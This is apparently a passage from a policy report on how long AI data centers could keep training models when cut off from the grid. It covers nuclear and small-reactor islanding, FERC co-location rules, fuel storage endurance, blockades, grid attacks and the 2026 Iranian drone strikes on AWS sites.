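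NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-17, Revision 1* explains that, under Criterion 17, the on-site power system has to be able to keep the core cool after outside power is lost. A reactor therefore doesn't become dangerous as soon as the grid fails, but cooling is still urgent. A reactor that has just shut down keeps producing about 6 percent of its full heat, which is more than 230 MW for one of Susquehanna's two units. The diesels are there to power the cooling, and they are far too small to run a data center.

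When a nuclear plant is cut off from the grid, its turbine suddenly loses almost all its load, and the plant has to get rid of the steam that was driving it. Most American plants can divert only part of their full steam flow, so the reactor normally shuts down automatically. A data center next door would help only a little. If a Susquehanna unit was producing 1,250 MW and the 300 MW campus became its only customer, the unit's load would instantly fall by 76 percent, and the remaining load could still swing by tens of megawatts.

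Some reactors outside the United States can keep running when they lose the grid. In the blackout of August 2003, nine reactors in the United States shut down, while four in Ontario disconnected from the grid and kept running at reduced power. Operators could reconnect those four within hours. An owner could in principle keep a data center running from a large reactor designed to do this. Under the standard operating rules, though, an American plant that has lost both of its outside circuits typically has a legal limit of 24 hours to restore one before it must begin shutting down. Once it has shut down, a large reactor needs outside power to restart, because its main coolant pumps draw more than the emergency diesels can spare.

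Refueling also interrupts the supply. Talen refueled one Susquehanna unit in spring 2025 and the other in spring 2026. With one unit out, the station can produce about 1,250 MW, or 670 MW less than Amazon's full contract. The grid makes up the difference, but a site cut off from the grid would need another source. Constellation's reactors, which are among the best-run in the country, produced 93 percent of their maximum output in the second quarter of 2026, according to Nuclear News. Over a year, the other 7 percent would equal about 25 days of full output per reactor.

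### Small reactors that might run alone

Designers of small modular reactors (SMRs) often say that their reactors don't need the grid. They may mean that a reactor can cool itself safely without outside power, or that it can keep supplying electricity to a customer. A data center needs both, but the evidence is much better for safe cooling than for continued supply.

Passive reactor designs cool the core with gravity and natural circulation, so they need no large pumps in an emergency, but they can still depend on the grid. The safety functions of GE Hitachi's ESBWR, a large passive reactor, can run on batteries, but the NRC's *Electric Power* describes two independent off-site sources for the plant's other equipment. NRC guidance calls for at least one circuit from the transmission network for passive designs, rather than the usual two outside supplies. A developer who wanted no grid connection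 would have to persuade the agency that nothing important depended on one.

NuScale, an American SMR company, has gone furthest in making that case. NRC's *Design-Specific Review Standard for NuScale SMR Design* applied Criterion 17 to the plant's outside power supply, as for any other plant. The agency later exempted the design from the criterion because none of its safety functions needed alternating current. NuScale also says that a single 77 MW module could power all the plant's equipment while the plant was cut off from the grid, and that small generators could start the plant from cold. Holtec and Westinghouse have made similar claims for some of their small designs. None of these companies has a running plant that could prove these claims.

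The closest working example is the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a Russian barge with two 35 MW reactors. Since 2019 it has supplied Pevek, an Arctic port whose small network has no link to the national grid. However, other power stations also supply that network, and a town's demand changes less sharply than a training cluster's. In China in 2023, engineers shut off the cooling systems of two small gas-cooled reactors while they were running, and both cooled down on their own. The test is good evidence of safety, but it did not show whether the reactors could have kept a customer supplied.

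An off-grid SMR would run into the same problems as an off-grid gas plant. A reactor changes its output over minutes, so the site would need batteries or other storage to keep up with the chips' power demand. TerraPower's design puts a large tank of molten salt between the reactor and the turbine, which would let the turbine speed up or slow down without disturbing the core. The tank still wouldn't cover changes in demand that take a fraction of a second.

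The site would also need spare reactors. X-energy's reactor produces 80 MW, so the 960 MW plant in Indiana would have twelve. If ten powered an 800 MW site and two were spares, the installed-to-load ratio would be 1.2, within the ordinary range for gas. X-energy's design can also refuel without shutting down. For a site with a single 300 MW reactor, a full spare would mean building a second, and most developers would surely rather use gas engines or the grid as backup.

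### The rules on connecting directly

Federal rules assume that a data center in the PJM region that connects directly to a reactor will keep using the grid, whatever the reactor can physically do. FERC has been writing those rules since the Susquehanna dispute. In November 2024, it rejected a contract that would have expanded direct sales there. Utility Dive notes that the replacement contract, which delivers power through the grid, doesn't need FERC's approval.

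Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026), in *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part*, trace what followed. FERC opened an inquiry in February 2025 and ruled in December that PJM's terms for co-located customers were too unclear and inconsistent to be fair. A data center beside a power station may still lean on the grid when its own plant is down. If it pays for little or no grid service, other customers cover the cost. A further order in June 2026 largely confirmed the ruling, and PJM must now offer these customers a choice of services:

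| Service | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Network service | Standard access, with an interruptible version until the needed upgrades are finished |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed amount of guaranteed supply, reserved for at least a year |
| Non-firm contract demand | Supply only when the lines have room to spare |

Suppose a 1,000 MW data center sits beside a reactor that can meet its whole load. If it reserves 250 MW of firm supply from the grid, it pays much less toward the grid than an ordinary customer of its size. When the reactor stops to refuel, the site has to cut its load by 750 MW, find other generation or hope that the lines have spare capacity. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that customers who accept interruptible service may also avoid costly upgrades and the years of delay they bring.

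PJM will enforce the limits on how much power these customers draw from the grid. According to Wilson and colleagues, a customer that twice ignores an order to cut its load will lose its service agreement. If its control equipment malfunctions, PJM will suspend service for up to 120 days, and a second malfunction ends the agreement. A co-located site therefore has strong commercial reasons to install fast switches, automatic controls and some backup generation. A foreign analyst might mistake this equipment for preparation to run through a blackout.

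FERC also narrowed an older discount that let utilities subtract a customer's own generation when calculating that customer's share of transmission costs. In future, only limited amounts of load at one location will qualify, with a threshold of 50 MW, though existing users have a three-year transition. PJM's definition of behind-the-meter generation, quoted in FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), already excludes capacity the plant has committed to the public grid, so an owner can't promise the same megawatts to both the grid and an on-site customer.

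The new services may take years to arrive. PJM proposed to start them in June 2029, but FERC asked it to justify the date and consider offering some of them sooner. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that in October FERC rejected most of a related PJM plan, which would have cut off large customers first if they had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. On November 16 the major grid operators filed new proposals for connecting large customers. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM wants to study new power plants and new large customers together in a one-year review.

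### Which arrangements would keep a site running

| Arrangement | If the grid goes dead | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear contract over the grid | The site has only its own backup | Common |
| Direct connection to a large American reactor | The reactor normally shuts down, and the site has only its own backup | Probably none since spring 2026 |
| Direct connection to a large reactor built to survive a grid failure | The site might keep running, at least for a while | No known data center |
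| Small reactors with a grid connection | Depends on the design and on what backs it up | Planned for 2030 or later |
| Several small reactors built to run and restart alone | The site should keep running | No working example at a data center |

Only the last arrangement would give a data center real autonomy, and nobody has built one. A direct connection to a large reactor provides less independence than it appears to, because the site would probably lose the reactor and the grid within seconds of each other. That would leave it worse off than a site with gas engines and no nuclear contract.

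A rival that judged American data centers by their nuclear deals would thus worry most about sites that a blackout would stop. Until at least 2030, nearly all large sites that can run without the grid will do so on gas. An off-grid cluster of small reactors with its own generators to start them would deserve closer attention, because a company in a hurry would be unlikely to choose one of the slowest ways to get power. A company planning for the 2030s might still want such a plant for its low emissions or steady fuel costs.

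## How long a cut-off site could keep training

Once a site has lost both its grid power and its fuel deliveries, it can run only on the fuel it has in store. Its endurance is the number of days it could then run at full load:

endurance = stored fuel energy × conversion efficiency ÷ site load

A 1 GW site uses 24 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day. If its tanks held 120 gigawatt-hours of fuel energy and its engines turned 40 percent of that into electricity, it would get 48 gigawatt-hours, enough for two days.

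The value of two days of stored fuel depends on how close the training run is to completion. The endurance ratio is endurance divided by the days of computing still needed. If the ratio is 1 or more, the site could finish the run on stored fuel. With two days of fuel, a run that needs one more day has a ratio of 2, and a run that needs 90 more days has a ratio of about 0.02.

Switching off half the chips barely changes the ratio, because the fuel lasts twice as long but the work also takes twice as long. Slowing all the chips down helps a little. Occam Edge cites Microsoft tests on older servers, in which capping the chips' speed cut peak power by 22 percent and performance by about 10 percent. If the whole site's load fell by 22 percent, 90 days of fuel would last 115 days and 90 days of work would take 100 days, so a ratio of 1 would rise to 1.15.

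### How long training takes

AI companies have published few training times lately. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, lists 89 days for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, 90 for xAI's Grok 3, 95 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Ninety days is therefore a fair figure for a large training run when these models were built, but the newest of them, Grok 3, dates from February 2025.

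Frontier training runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI expected this growth to stop when runs reached about nine months, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. It assumed that algorithms become 3 times as effective each year and chips 1.35 times, or 4.05 times together. A run that lasts T years and has to end on a fixed date starts with technology T years older than what is available on that date, so its result is proportional to T ÷ 4.05^T. That expression peaks at T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, which is 0.715 years or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Faster progress would shorten the best length.

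More recent figures suggest that some important runs could be much shorter than 90 days. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, discusses company statements that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including later stages. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days. At that pace, 10²⁶ operations would take 26 days. A gigawatt site has several times the power of the cluster that trained Grok 3, so it might need about a week or less.

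A company with a gigawatt of power would probably train a bigger model, and Anthropic's strongest models may well have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. But an analyst who assumed every run takes 90 days could badly underestimate how much of a run a site could complete on a week of fuel.

The end of a training run is also becoming harder to define. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages, pretraining on text and then reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, infers from published performance curves that OpenAI and Anthropic also pretrain existing models further. If he is right, a company can stop at many points and still have a usable model.

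Most research computing happens outside final runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. This work has no natural end date, so an endurance ratio can't be calculated for it, and each extra day of power is about as useful as the one before.

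A site that could keep training for six weeks while cut off might spare its owner a serious setback, even if no training run finished in that time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on his company's decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

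### What a gigawatt burns

At about 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, a common figure for gas engines, a 1 GW site needs 204 billion Btu of fuel a day. A cubic foot of natural gas contains roughly 1,000 Btu, so the site burns about 0.2 billion cubic feet (Bcf) a day. The gas contract that Holbrook and colleagues describe gives the same rate. A gallon of diesel contains about 128,000 Btu, so the same site would burn about 1.6 million gallons a day, or one 8,000-gallon tanker truck about every seven minutes.

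Gas cooled to a liquid takes up about one six-hundredth of the space. The table shows what a 1 GW site would have to store in each form.

| Time at full load | Natural gas | The same gas as a liquid | Diesel instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.2 Bcf | 2.5 million gallons | 1.6 million gallons |
| 48 hours | 0.4 Bcf | 5 million gallons | 3.2 million gallons |
| 90 days | 18 Bcf | about 225 million gallons | 144 million gallons |

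A large combined-cycle plant would need about a third less fuel.

Data center operators commonly keep 24 to 48 hours of diesel on site. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12. If a 1 GW site had 333 backup generators of 3 MW each, two days of fuel would mean a tank of about 9,600 gallons beside each generator, and the site would look like any other large data center from above.

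Many sites with their own gas plants may have less than this, because some developers install little or no diesel backup. Pandey and colleagues describe a permit application from the developer Nexus for 613 MW of gas engines and 152 MW of diesel generators. Those generators could produce only about a quarter as much power as the gas engines, however big their fuel tanks were.

Ninety days of fuel for a 1 GW data center would be hard to hide. The export terminal at Sabine Pass in Louisiana, one of the largest in the United States, has five liquefied natural gas (LNG) tanks, each about 250 feet across. Together they hold about 17 Bcf, which would run the data center for 85 days, so it would need slightly more storage than that. Diesel would require about fourteen tanks of 250,000 barrels each, and some 18,000 truckloads to fill them. Satellite images would show the tanks long before they were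 full, since a large LNG tank typically takes two or three years to build.

Underground storage would be less conspicuous than tanks. A salt cavern can hold several billion cubic feet of gas with little on the surface except wellheads and compressors, although it needs the right geology and leaves permit records. A site with its own gas wells and treatment equipment could run even longer, because it would keep producing fuel. In either case, counting tanks would underestimate how long the site could run.

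The next table gives the endurance ratio for several amounts of storage. The 45-day column represents the average work left if the cutoff comes at a random moment in a 90-day run. The last column represents a length close to the longest run that Epoch AI thinks worthwhile.

| Storage at a 1 GW site | 7 days of work left | 45 days left | 90 days left | 260 days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries for 4 hours | 0.02 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
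| Diesel for 48 hours | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| Diesel for 7 days | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Five Sabine Pass tanks | 12 | 1.9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Under NRC guidance, nuclear plants usually keep seven days of diesel for their emergency generators. That much would be generous but plausible at a data center. The site could finish a training run on it only if the cutoff came in the last week, or if the whole run was as short as the 10²⁶ example suggests.

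### When gas and electricity fail together

A gas plant that depends on a pipeline could run for almost no time after being cut off, because its only reserve is the gas already in the pipe. Crusoe chose a 16-inch line for one of its plants at Abilene. Ten miles of 16-inch pipe at 800 pounds per square inch would hold about 4 million cubic feet, which a 1 GW site would burn in half an hour. The site couldn't use all of it, because the pressure would soon fall too low for the engines. Batteries that last two to four hours would probably power the site for longer than the gas in the pipe.

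How long such a site could keep training depends on whether gas keeps flowing. Holbrook and colleagues explain that a firm contract entitles the buyer to a maximum daily quantity, while a pipeline company can cut back interruptible service whenever capacity is tight. The protections they list include a second, independent pipeline and spare compressors at the plant.

A second pipeline may not help if the whole region is short of gas. In February 2021, ice blocked wells and processing plants during a severe freeze in Texas, and the state's gas production fell by almost half within days. Power stations also froze. The grid operator ordered utilities to cut as much as 20,000 MW of demand to prevent a total collapse, and the blackouts lasted nearly three days.

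Some of the circuits that utilities switched off supplied gas wells, processing plants and compressors, so even less gas reached the power stations, and more of them shut down. Federal investigators later found that fuel problems, mostly with gas, caused 31 percent of the generator failures and frozen equipment caused 44 percent.

During the freeze, an AI campus with its own gas plant might have lost its grid connection and its fuel in the same week, without any attack. Firm contracts would not have guaranteed gas, because many sellers declared that the freeze had released them from their obligations. A 48-hour supply of diesel would have run out about a day before the blackouts ended, and trucks were struggling on icy roads.

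### Diesel or liquefied gas

A developer who wants to keep running after pipeline gas is cut off can install machines that burn either gas or diesel, or store LNG on the site. Many turbines come in a dual-fuel version that can switch fuels without stopping. Most gas engines on order for data centers use spark plugs and can't run on diesel, and fuel cells can't either. Sites that rely on either would need LNG or separate diesel generators.

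Diesel is easier to store than liquefied natural gas because it needs no refrigeration, and any fuel distributor can deliver more. But it burns dirtier than gas, so air permits often limit the hours a plant may use it. It also deteriorates over a year or two, so operators must treat or replace it.

LNG has to stay at about −260 degrees Fahrenheit and takes up about 50 percent more space than diesel for the same energy. A big tank loses roughly 0.05 percent of its contents a day as the liquid warms and evaporates. For 18 Bcf, that would be 9 million cubic feet a day, but a running plant could burn this gas, since it is less than 5 percent of the plant's daily use.

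Neither choice is a sign of war planning when the amounts are modest. Power stations in New England keep oil for winter days when pipelines are full, and many American gas utilities have LNG tanks for the same reason. A typical tank holds about 1 Bcf, enough to generate a gigawatt for five days. Some data centers also use trucked gas while they wait for a pipeline. Holbrook and colleagues report that VoltaGrid brings in compressed gas this way. Trucking doesn't extend how long a site can run once deliveries stop.

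### Reactors between refuelings

A reactor stores far more energy than any tank farm, so the main limit is its next refueling stop. Many large reactors refuel about every 18 months, or 548 days. A 90-day training run that starts on a random day runs into a refueling only if one is due within those 90 days. The chance of avoiding it is therefore 1 − 90 ÷ 548, or about 84 percent.

That figure ignores the outage, which usually takes about a month. If the run starts on a random day when the reactor is already operating, the chance is 83 percent. The chance is lower for longer runs, falling to only about 50 percent for a run of 8.6 months. It also falls when a site needs more than one reactor. At a station like Susquehanna, whose two units refuel in alternate years, a 90-day run that needed both would have a 75 percent chance.

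Most owners would plan training around refueling. Refueling dates are set long in advance, so a company could start its run just after one and have well over a year before the next, although an unexpected shutdown could still interrupt the work.

All of these figures assume that the reactor can supply the site without the grid. Large American reactors normally can't, so their refueling schedules hardly affect how long a cut-off site could keep training.

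### What would stop a site that still had fuel

Pandey and colleagues estimate that a 2 GW plant with 500 engines would need more than 2,000 minor services a year, if each engine were serviced every 2,000 running hours. A 1 GW plant would need about 20 a week. Over 90 days (2,160 hours), almost every engine that ran without a break would come due for service once. Without enough oil, filters and spark plugs for all of them, the crew would have to put off the work and accept more breakdowns.

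The number of bigger overhauls needed depends on the ages of the engines. Holbrook and colleagues give Caterpillar's example of work on the top of the engine after 20,000 hours and a major overhaul after 80,000. In a fleet of 250 engines with evenly spread ages, about 27 would need the top-of-engine work over 90 days and about seven would need a major overhaul. A fleet whose engines all started at once would need neither for more than two years, and then nearly every engine would need the top-of-engine work at about the same time.

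Turbines need less frequent service, but repairs are harder. Occam Edge uses an illustrative breakdown rate of 3 to 5 percent, which would leave one or two turbines out of 41 broken at any time. That assumes they can be repaired, so the number would grow without spare parts. Pandey and colleagues note that only four companies make most of the West's turbine blades. Fuel-cell stacks last five or six years, so in a plant with stacks of mixed ages, 4 or 5 percent would wear out in 90 days.

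Chips fail often enough to interrupt training but probably not to end it. Llama 3's training was interrupted 419 times in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day, or one every half hour. Many of the faults were in software or other hardware, but even if each had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost only about 4 percent of its chips in 90 days. A larger cluster is more likely to lose time to constant restarts, unless its software can isolate a fault without stopping everything.

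Some problems need an engineer rather than a spare part. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 chips, describes a run that slowed by 22 percent when its engineers expanded it from 16 servers to 60. To recover the lost speed, they had to change how they divided the model among the chips. Software engineers often work far from the data center, so a site with no outside network would have to rely on whoever was inside. The power plant also needs crews around the clock. There seem to be no public figures on how long a gigawatt campus could run with only the people on site.

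Water could run out before diesel does. Removing a gigawatt of heat by evaporation alone takes more than 9 million gallons of water a day, nearly six times the volume of diesel the site would burn. Sites with sealed cooling loops and dry coolers need very little water, but they use more electricity on hot days. Some power plants also need water. Occam Edge found that 46 of the 60 rented turbines at Colossus 2 relied on injections of purified water to limit pollution. Engines cooled by radiators need hardly any water.

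Network links matter most when a run is spread over several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* names GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as models trained across multiple clusters. When the clusters have to exchange results at every step, cutting the links between them would stop the run even if each had plenty of fuel. But Occam Edge describes a Google DeepMind experiment that trained one model across four American regions without keeping them synchronized. In such a design, the other regions might continue without the isolated site. That site could continue alone only if it had its own copy of the model and enough training data, and someone might have to carry the finished model out on a drive.

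## What on-site power protects against in a blockade, a cyberattack or a strike

An on-site power plant protects a data center mainly from trouble on the public grid. It helps much less when someone attacks the fuel supply, and hardly at all when drones or missiles hit the site. The table compares three 1 GW sites. The grid-fed site keeps 48 hours of diesel. The gas site burns pipeline gas in its own engines and has batteries for a few hours, but no diesel. The reactor site has reactors that can keep powering it without the grid. No data center has such reactors yet.

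| Threat | Grid-fed site | Pipeline-fed gas site | Site with island-capable reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade of fuel imports | Depends on the country's fuels and stocks | Barely affected on domestic gas; in trouble within weeks on imported gas | Runs until refueling |
| Cyberattack on the public grid | Runs for two days on diesel | Runs as long as gas flows | Keeps running |
| Damage to the grid away from the site | Runs for two days on diesel | Runs as long as gas flows | Keeps running |
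| Attack on the fuel supply | May notice nothing | Stops within hours | Keeps running |
| Strike on the site | Probably stops | Probably stops | Probably stops, with some risk of a nuclear accident |

### Blockades and geography

A naval blockade would barely affect a gas-fired site in Texas, because its fuel comes from domestic wells. A 1 GW site burns about 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, while the United States, the world's largest LNG exporter, exported about 15 billion cubic feet a day in 2025. A blockade that kept export tankers in port would leave more gas for domestic buyers. The site might run short of imported engine parts or replacement chips, but that would probably take months.

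Taiwan imports about 96 percent of its energy. It makes more than 40 percent of its electricity from LNG but stores only about 11 days' worth of the fuel. An on-site gas plant there would depend on the same import terminals as the public power stations. A data center running on that plant might even lose power before one on the grid, because the grid also has wind, solar and coal plants, and Taiwan stores more than a month's supply of coal.

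How long the gas lasted would depend on who got it. Taiwan uses roughly 2.8 Bcf a day, so 11 days' supply is about 31 Bcf. That would run a 1 GW site for five months if the government gave it all the gas, but homes, hospitals and chip factories would need the same gas. Nuclear reactors would ease the problem, but Taiwan shut its last one in May 2025.

Japan also imports nearly all its gas and typically stores two or three weeks' supply. It has restarted more than a dozen reactors since the Fukushima accident, so its grid would lose less power in a blockade than Taiwan's. Singapore makes about 95 percent of its electricity from imported gas. Some of that gas comes by pipeline from its neighbors, and a blockade of tankers would not stop it.

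An importer can also lose fuel when no warship is near its coast. About a fifth of the world's LNG normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, most of it bound for Asia. Iran closed the strait during the war that began in February 2026. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the closure as Iran's main way of imposing economic costs on its enemies.

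A rival might use diplomacy instead of a blockade to cut off access to a data center, and an on-site gas plant would not prevent that. Two US Naval War College professors discuss the data centers in Johor, Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore, in an analysis for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. They find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, but think it might use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies access to the sites.

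### Trouble on the grid

The best-documented cyberattacks on power grids caused short outages. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and crews restored it by hand within about six hours. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Ordinary backup diesel generators would have kept a data center running through both outages, so a full on-site plant would have added no protection.

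Outages from physical damage can last longer. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 customers without power, some of them for four days or more. A site with 48 hours of diesel would have needed more fuel by truck, while a gas site would probably have kept running. Large transformers can take years to replace, so a state that damaged many of them at once could cause a far longer outage, and on-site power is most useful in such a case.

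Even then, the gas site depends indirectly on the grid if its pipeline uses electric compressors, as the 2021 Texas blackouts showed. Disconnecting from the grid also doesn't keep hackers out of the site's computers or its power plant's controls.

Ukraine's experience also shows why the reactor in the table has to be able to keep running when disconnected from the grid. On November 23, 2022, Russian missiles damaged so much of the network that every Ukrainian nuclear plant lost its grid connection. The reactors stopped supplying power even though no missile had hit them. A data center that relied on an ordinary large reactor would have lost power too.

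A drone caused a smaller version of this problem on May 17, 2026, at Barakah, the UAE's only nuclear plant. The Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* reports that it hit an electrical generator outside the inner security perimeter, and Unit 3 had to rely on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours. The association calls this the first known case of a military attack cutting off outside power to an operating commercial reactor, though the events of November 2022 make that claim doubtful. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026) reports that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later approved of the plant's response.

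### An attack on the fuel supply

Cutting off gas would hurt the gas site most. It has only the gas in the pipe and a few hours of battery power, whereas the US grid gets about 60 percent of its electricity from sources other than gas. A company that leaves the grid for its own gas plant replaces a supply with thousands of generators and several fuels with one that may depend on a single pipeline.

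A cyberattack can cause such a cutoff without an explosion. In May 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel to the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed shut for about six days. A gas-powered site that lost its pipeline for that long would need six days of stored fuel, three times what a data center commonly keeps.

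A gas plant moves the weak point a rival could target from the grid to the pipeline. A reactor removes both weak points, and a very large store of fuel could do the same until it ran out.

### The strikes of March 1, 2026

The clearest evidence about direct attacks comes from the Gulf. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that, by AWS's account, these were direct hits, while a strike nearby damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain.

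Backup generators did not keep the first site hit running. CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East* quotes AWS as saying that the fire department shut off power to the building and its generators while it fought the fire. Even a data center with a gas plant next door would probably have lost power, since firefighters don't want live electrical equipment in a burning building.

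AWS divides its UAE region into three "availability zones", groups of data centers with independent power and network links, so that a failure in one doesn't take down the others. The strikes disabled two of the three. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that, according to AWS, the drones damaged the buildings and disrupted power delivery, and water from the firefighting caused further damage in some cases. Cooling systems also needed repair.

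AWS first said it would need several hours to reconnect the first zone hit, then said recovery would take "at least a day". Services in the UAE were still disrupted on March 11. In September, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS had given up on recovering data held only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline, and the company was still replacing equipment more than six months after the strikes.

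Most customers had moved their work to AWS regions elsewhere by then, using backups or data they could still reach. An AI company could also keep a recent copy of a partly trained model at another site, but it would need somewhere to continue training, and a spare gigawatt of AI chips is far harder to find than server space for a bank's website.

Iran's reasons for the strikes are still in dispute. RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the UAE sites, because the drones were accurate enough to hit such large targets and an Iranian news agency later listed American technology facilities as legitimate targets. The target in Bahrain is less certain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, says the drone there may have narrowly missed the data center or been aimed at something else. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers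 in UAE, Bahrain* that Iran's Fars News Agency called the Bahrain attack deliberate and said it was meant to find out how such centers supported the enemy's military.

Nobody has published evidence that any military was using the three sites. RUSI doubts that Iran knew whether one was, and suggests that Iran wanted to frighten investors, disrupt daily life and send a message to companies that work with the US military. Just Security adds that the laws of war do not allow attacking a building to find out whether it is a military target.

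None of these motives has much to do with stopping an AI project, so the strikes are weak evidence that states will bomb one another's training runs. They are good evidence of what a few drones can do to a data center, and they show that a state at war may hit one for reasons its owner can't control.

Iran struck in Bahrain again in July, after a short ceasefire collapsed, and its Revolutionary Guard claimed to have "destroyed" an AWS site with cruise missiles. European satellite images show damage at two Amazon sites there but are too coarse to show how much, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centers in the region by August.

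### The threat against Stargate UAE

On April 3, 2026, Iran threatened a much larger AI site, Stargate UAE. This planned 1 GW cluster near Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI will use, is the first phase of a 5 GW campus. President Trump had threatened to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination plants. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens complete and utter annihilation of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026) quotes a video reply from an Iranian military spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari. He said that if the United States went ahead, Iran would destroy Israel's power plants, energy infrastructure and information technology, along with similar companies in the region that had American shareholders. The video then zoomed in on the Stargate site.

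The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) notes that the Guard had named 18 American technology companies as targets a few days earlier, but had not yet singled out a facility. Zolfaghari's threat depended on what the United States might do to Iran's electricity supply, and had nothing to do with what Stargate would compute or where it would get its power. A private power plant would not have made the site safer, and might have fitted the threat in two ways.

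Iran seems to have left Stargate alone, but it retaliated elsewhere for attacks on its infrastructure. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 18, 2026* (2026) says that Iran struck a power and desalination plant in Kuwait, probably in response to an alleged American strike on an Iranian desalination plant the day before. The Guard presented its July attack on AWS in Bahrain as retaliation for the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026).

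The UAE's response to the Iranian attacks suggests which defenses its officials think matter. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, describes plans to split most of the 5 GW campus among several locations, add interceptors and jamming equipment, and perhaps build some facilities underground. One source also mentioned blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned and that it kept the details under review. Backup power would help only if the rest of the site survived.

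### What Ukraine's small generators saved

Ukraine has tested local generation under attack for longer than any other country. In spring 2024, Russian attacks destroyed or disabled about 9 GW of its generating capacity, equal to half of its peak demand the previous winter. That June, President Zelensky set a goal of building up to 1 GW of small gas-fired plants by the end of 2024 and another 4 GW in the following years. Foreign donors also sent generators for hospitals, water pumps and heating plants.

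Small generators can keep a hospital's lights on or a city's water running when the grid fails. They are also poor targets, since destroying a 3 MW engine with an expensive missile achieves little. Because the engines are spread out, an attacker has to find and hit each one separately.

They could not replace what Ukraine had lost. The first year's goal was about a ninth of the capacity that the spring attacks had knocked out, and rolling blackouts continued through the next two winters. The generators also needed fuel. In October 2025, Russia attacked Ukraine's gas fields and processing plants, and by widely reported estimates stopped about half of the country's gas production. Ukraine then had to import more gas to get through the winter.

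An AI campus would get only part of the benefit. A 1 GW site needs as much power as Ukraine hoped to add in small plants in all of 2024, and needs it in one place. Hundreds of small engines protect the site well against breakdowns and fairly well against a single hit. But they stand side by side and serve one group of buildings, so an attacker could aim at the computers instead. The closest equivalent to Ukraine's approach would be a company that trained its models at many small sites, each with its own power supply.

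### What a rival has left

Suppose a rival state wants to stop a training run in Texas. If the site depends on the grid, the rival could try to black out the grid for longer than the site's backup diesel lasts, perhaps without anyone proving who did it. An on-site gas plant that can run disconnected from the grid removes that option, but the rival could still attack the gas supply or try to hack the site. If the site also has reactors or months of stored fuel, attacking the supply from a distance achieves little, and the rival's main remaining options are to sabotage the site from inside, hack it or strike it.

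A strike would be hard to stop once launched. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, notes that companies don't design data centers to withstand military attack, and that these large sites are difficult to hide and very expensive to protect. An on-site power plant makes the site larger and puts more essential equipment in the open. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that technology companies have no air defenses of their own.

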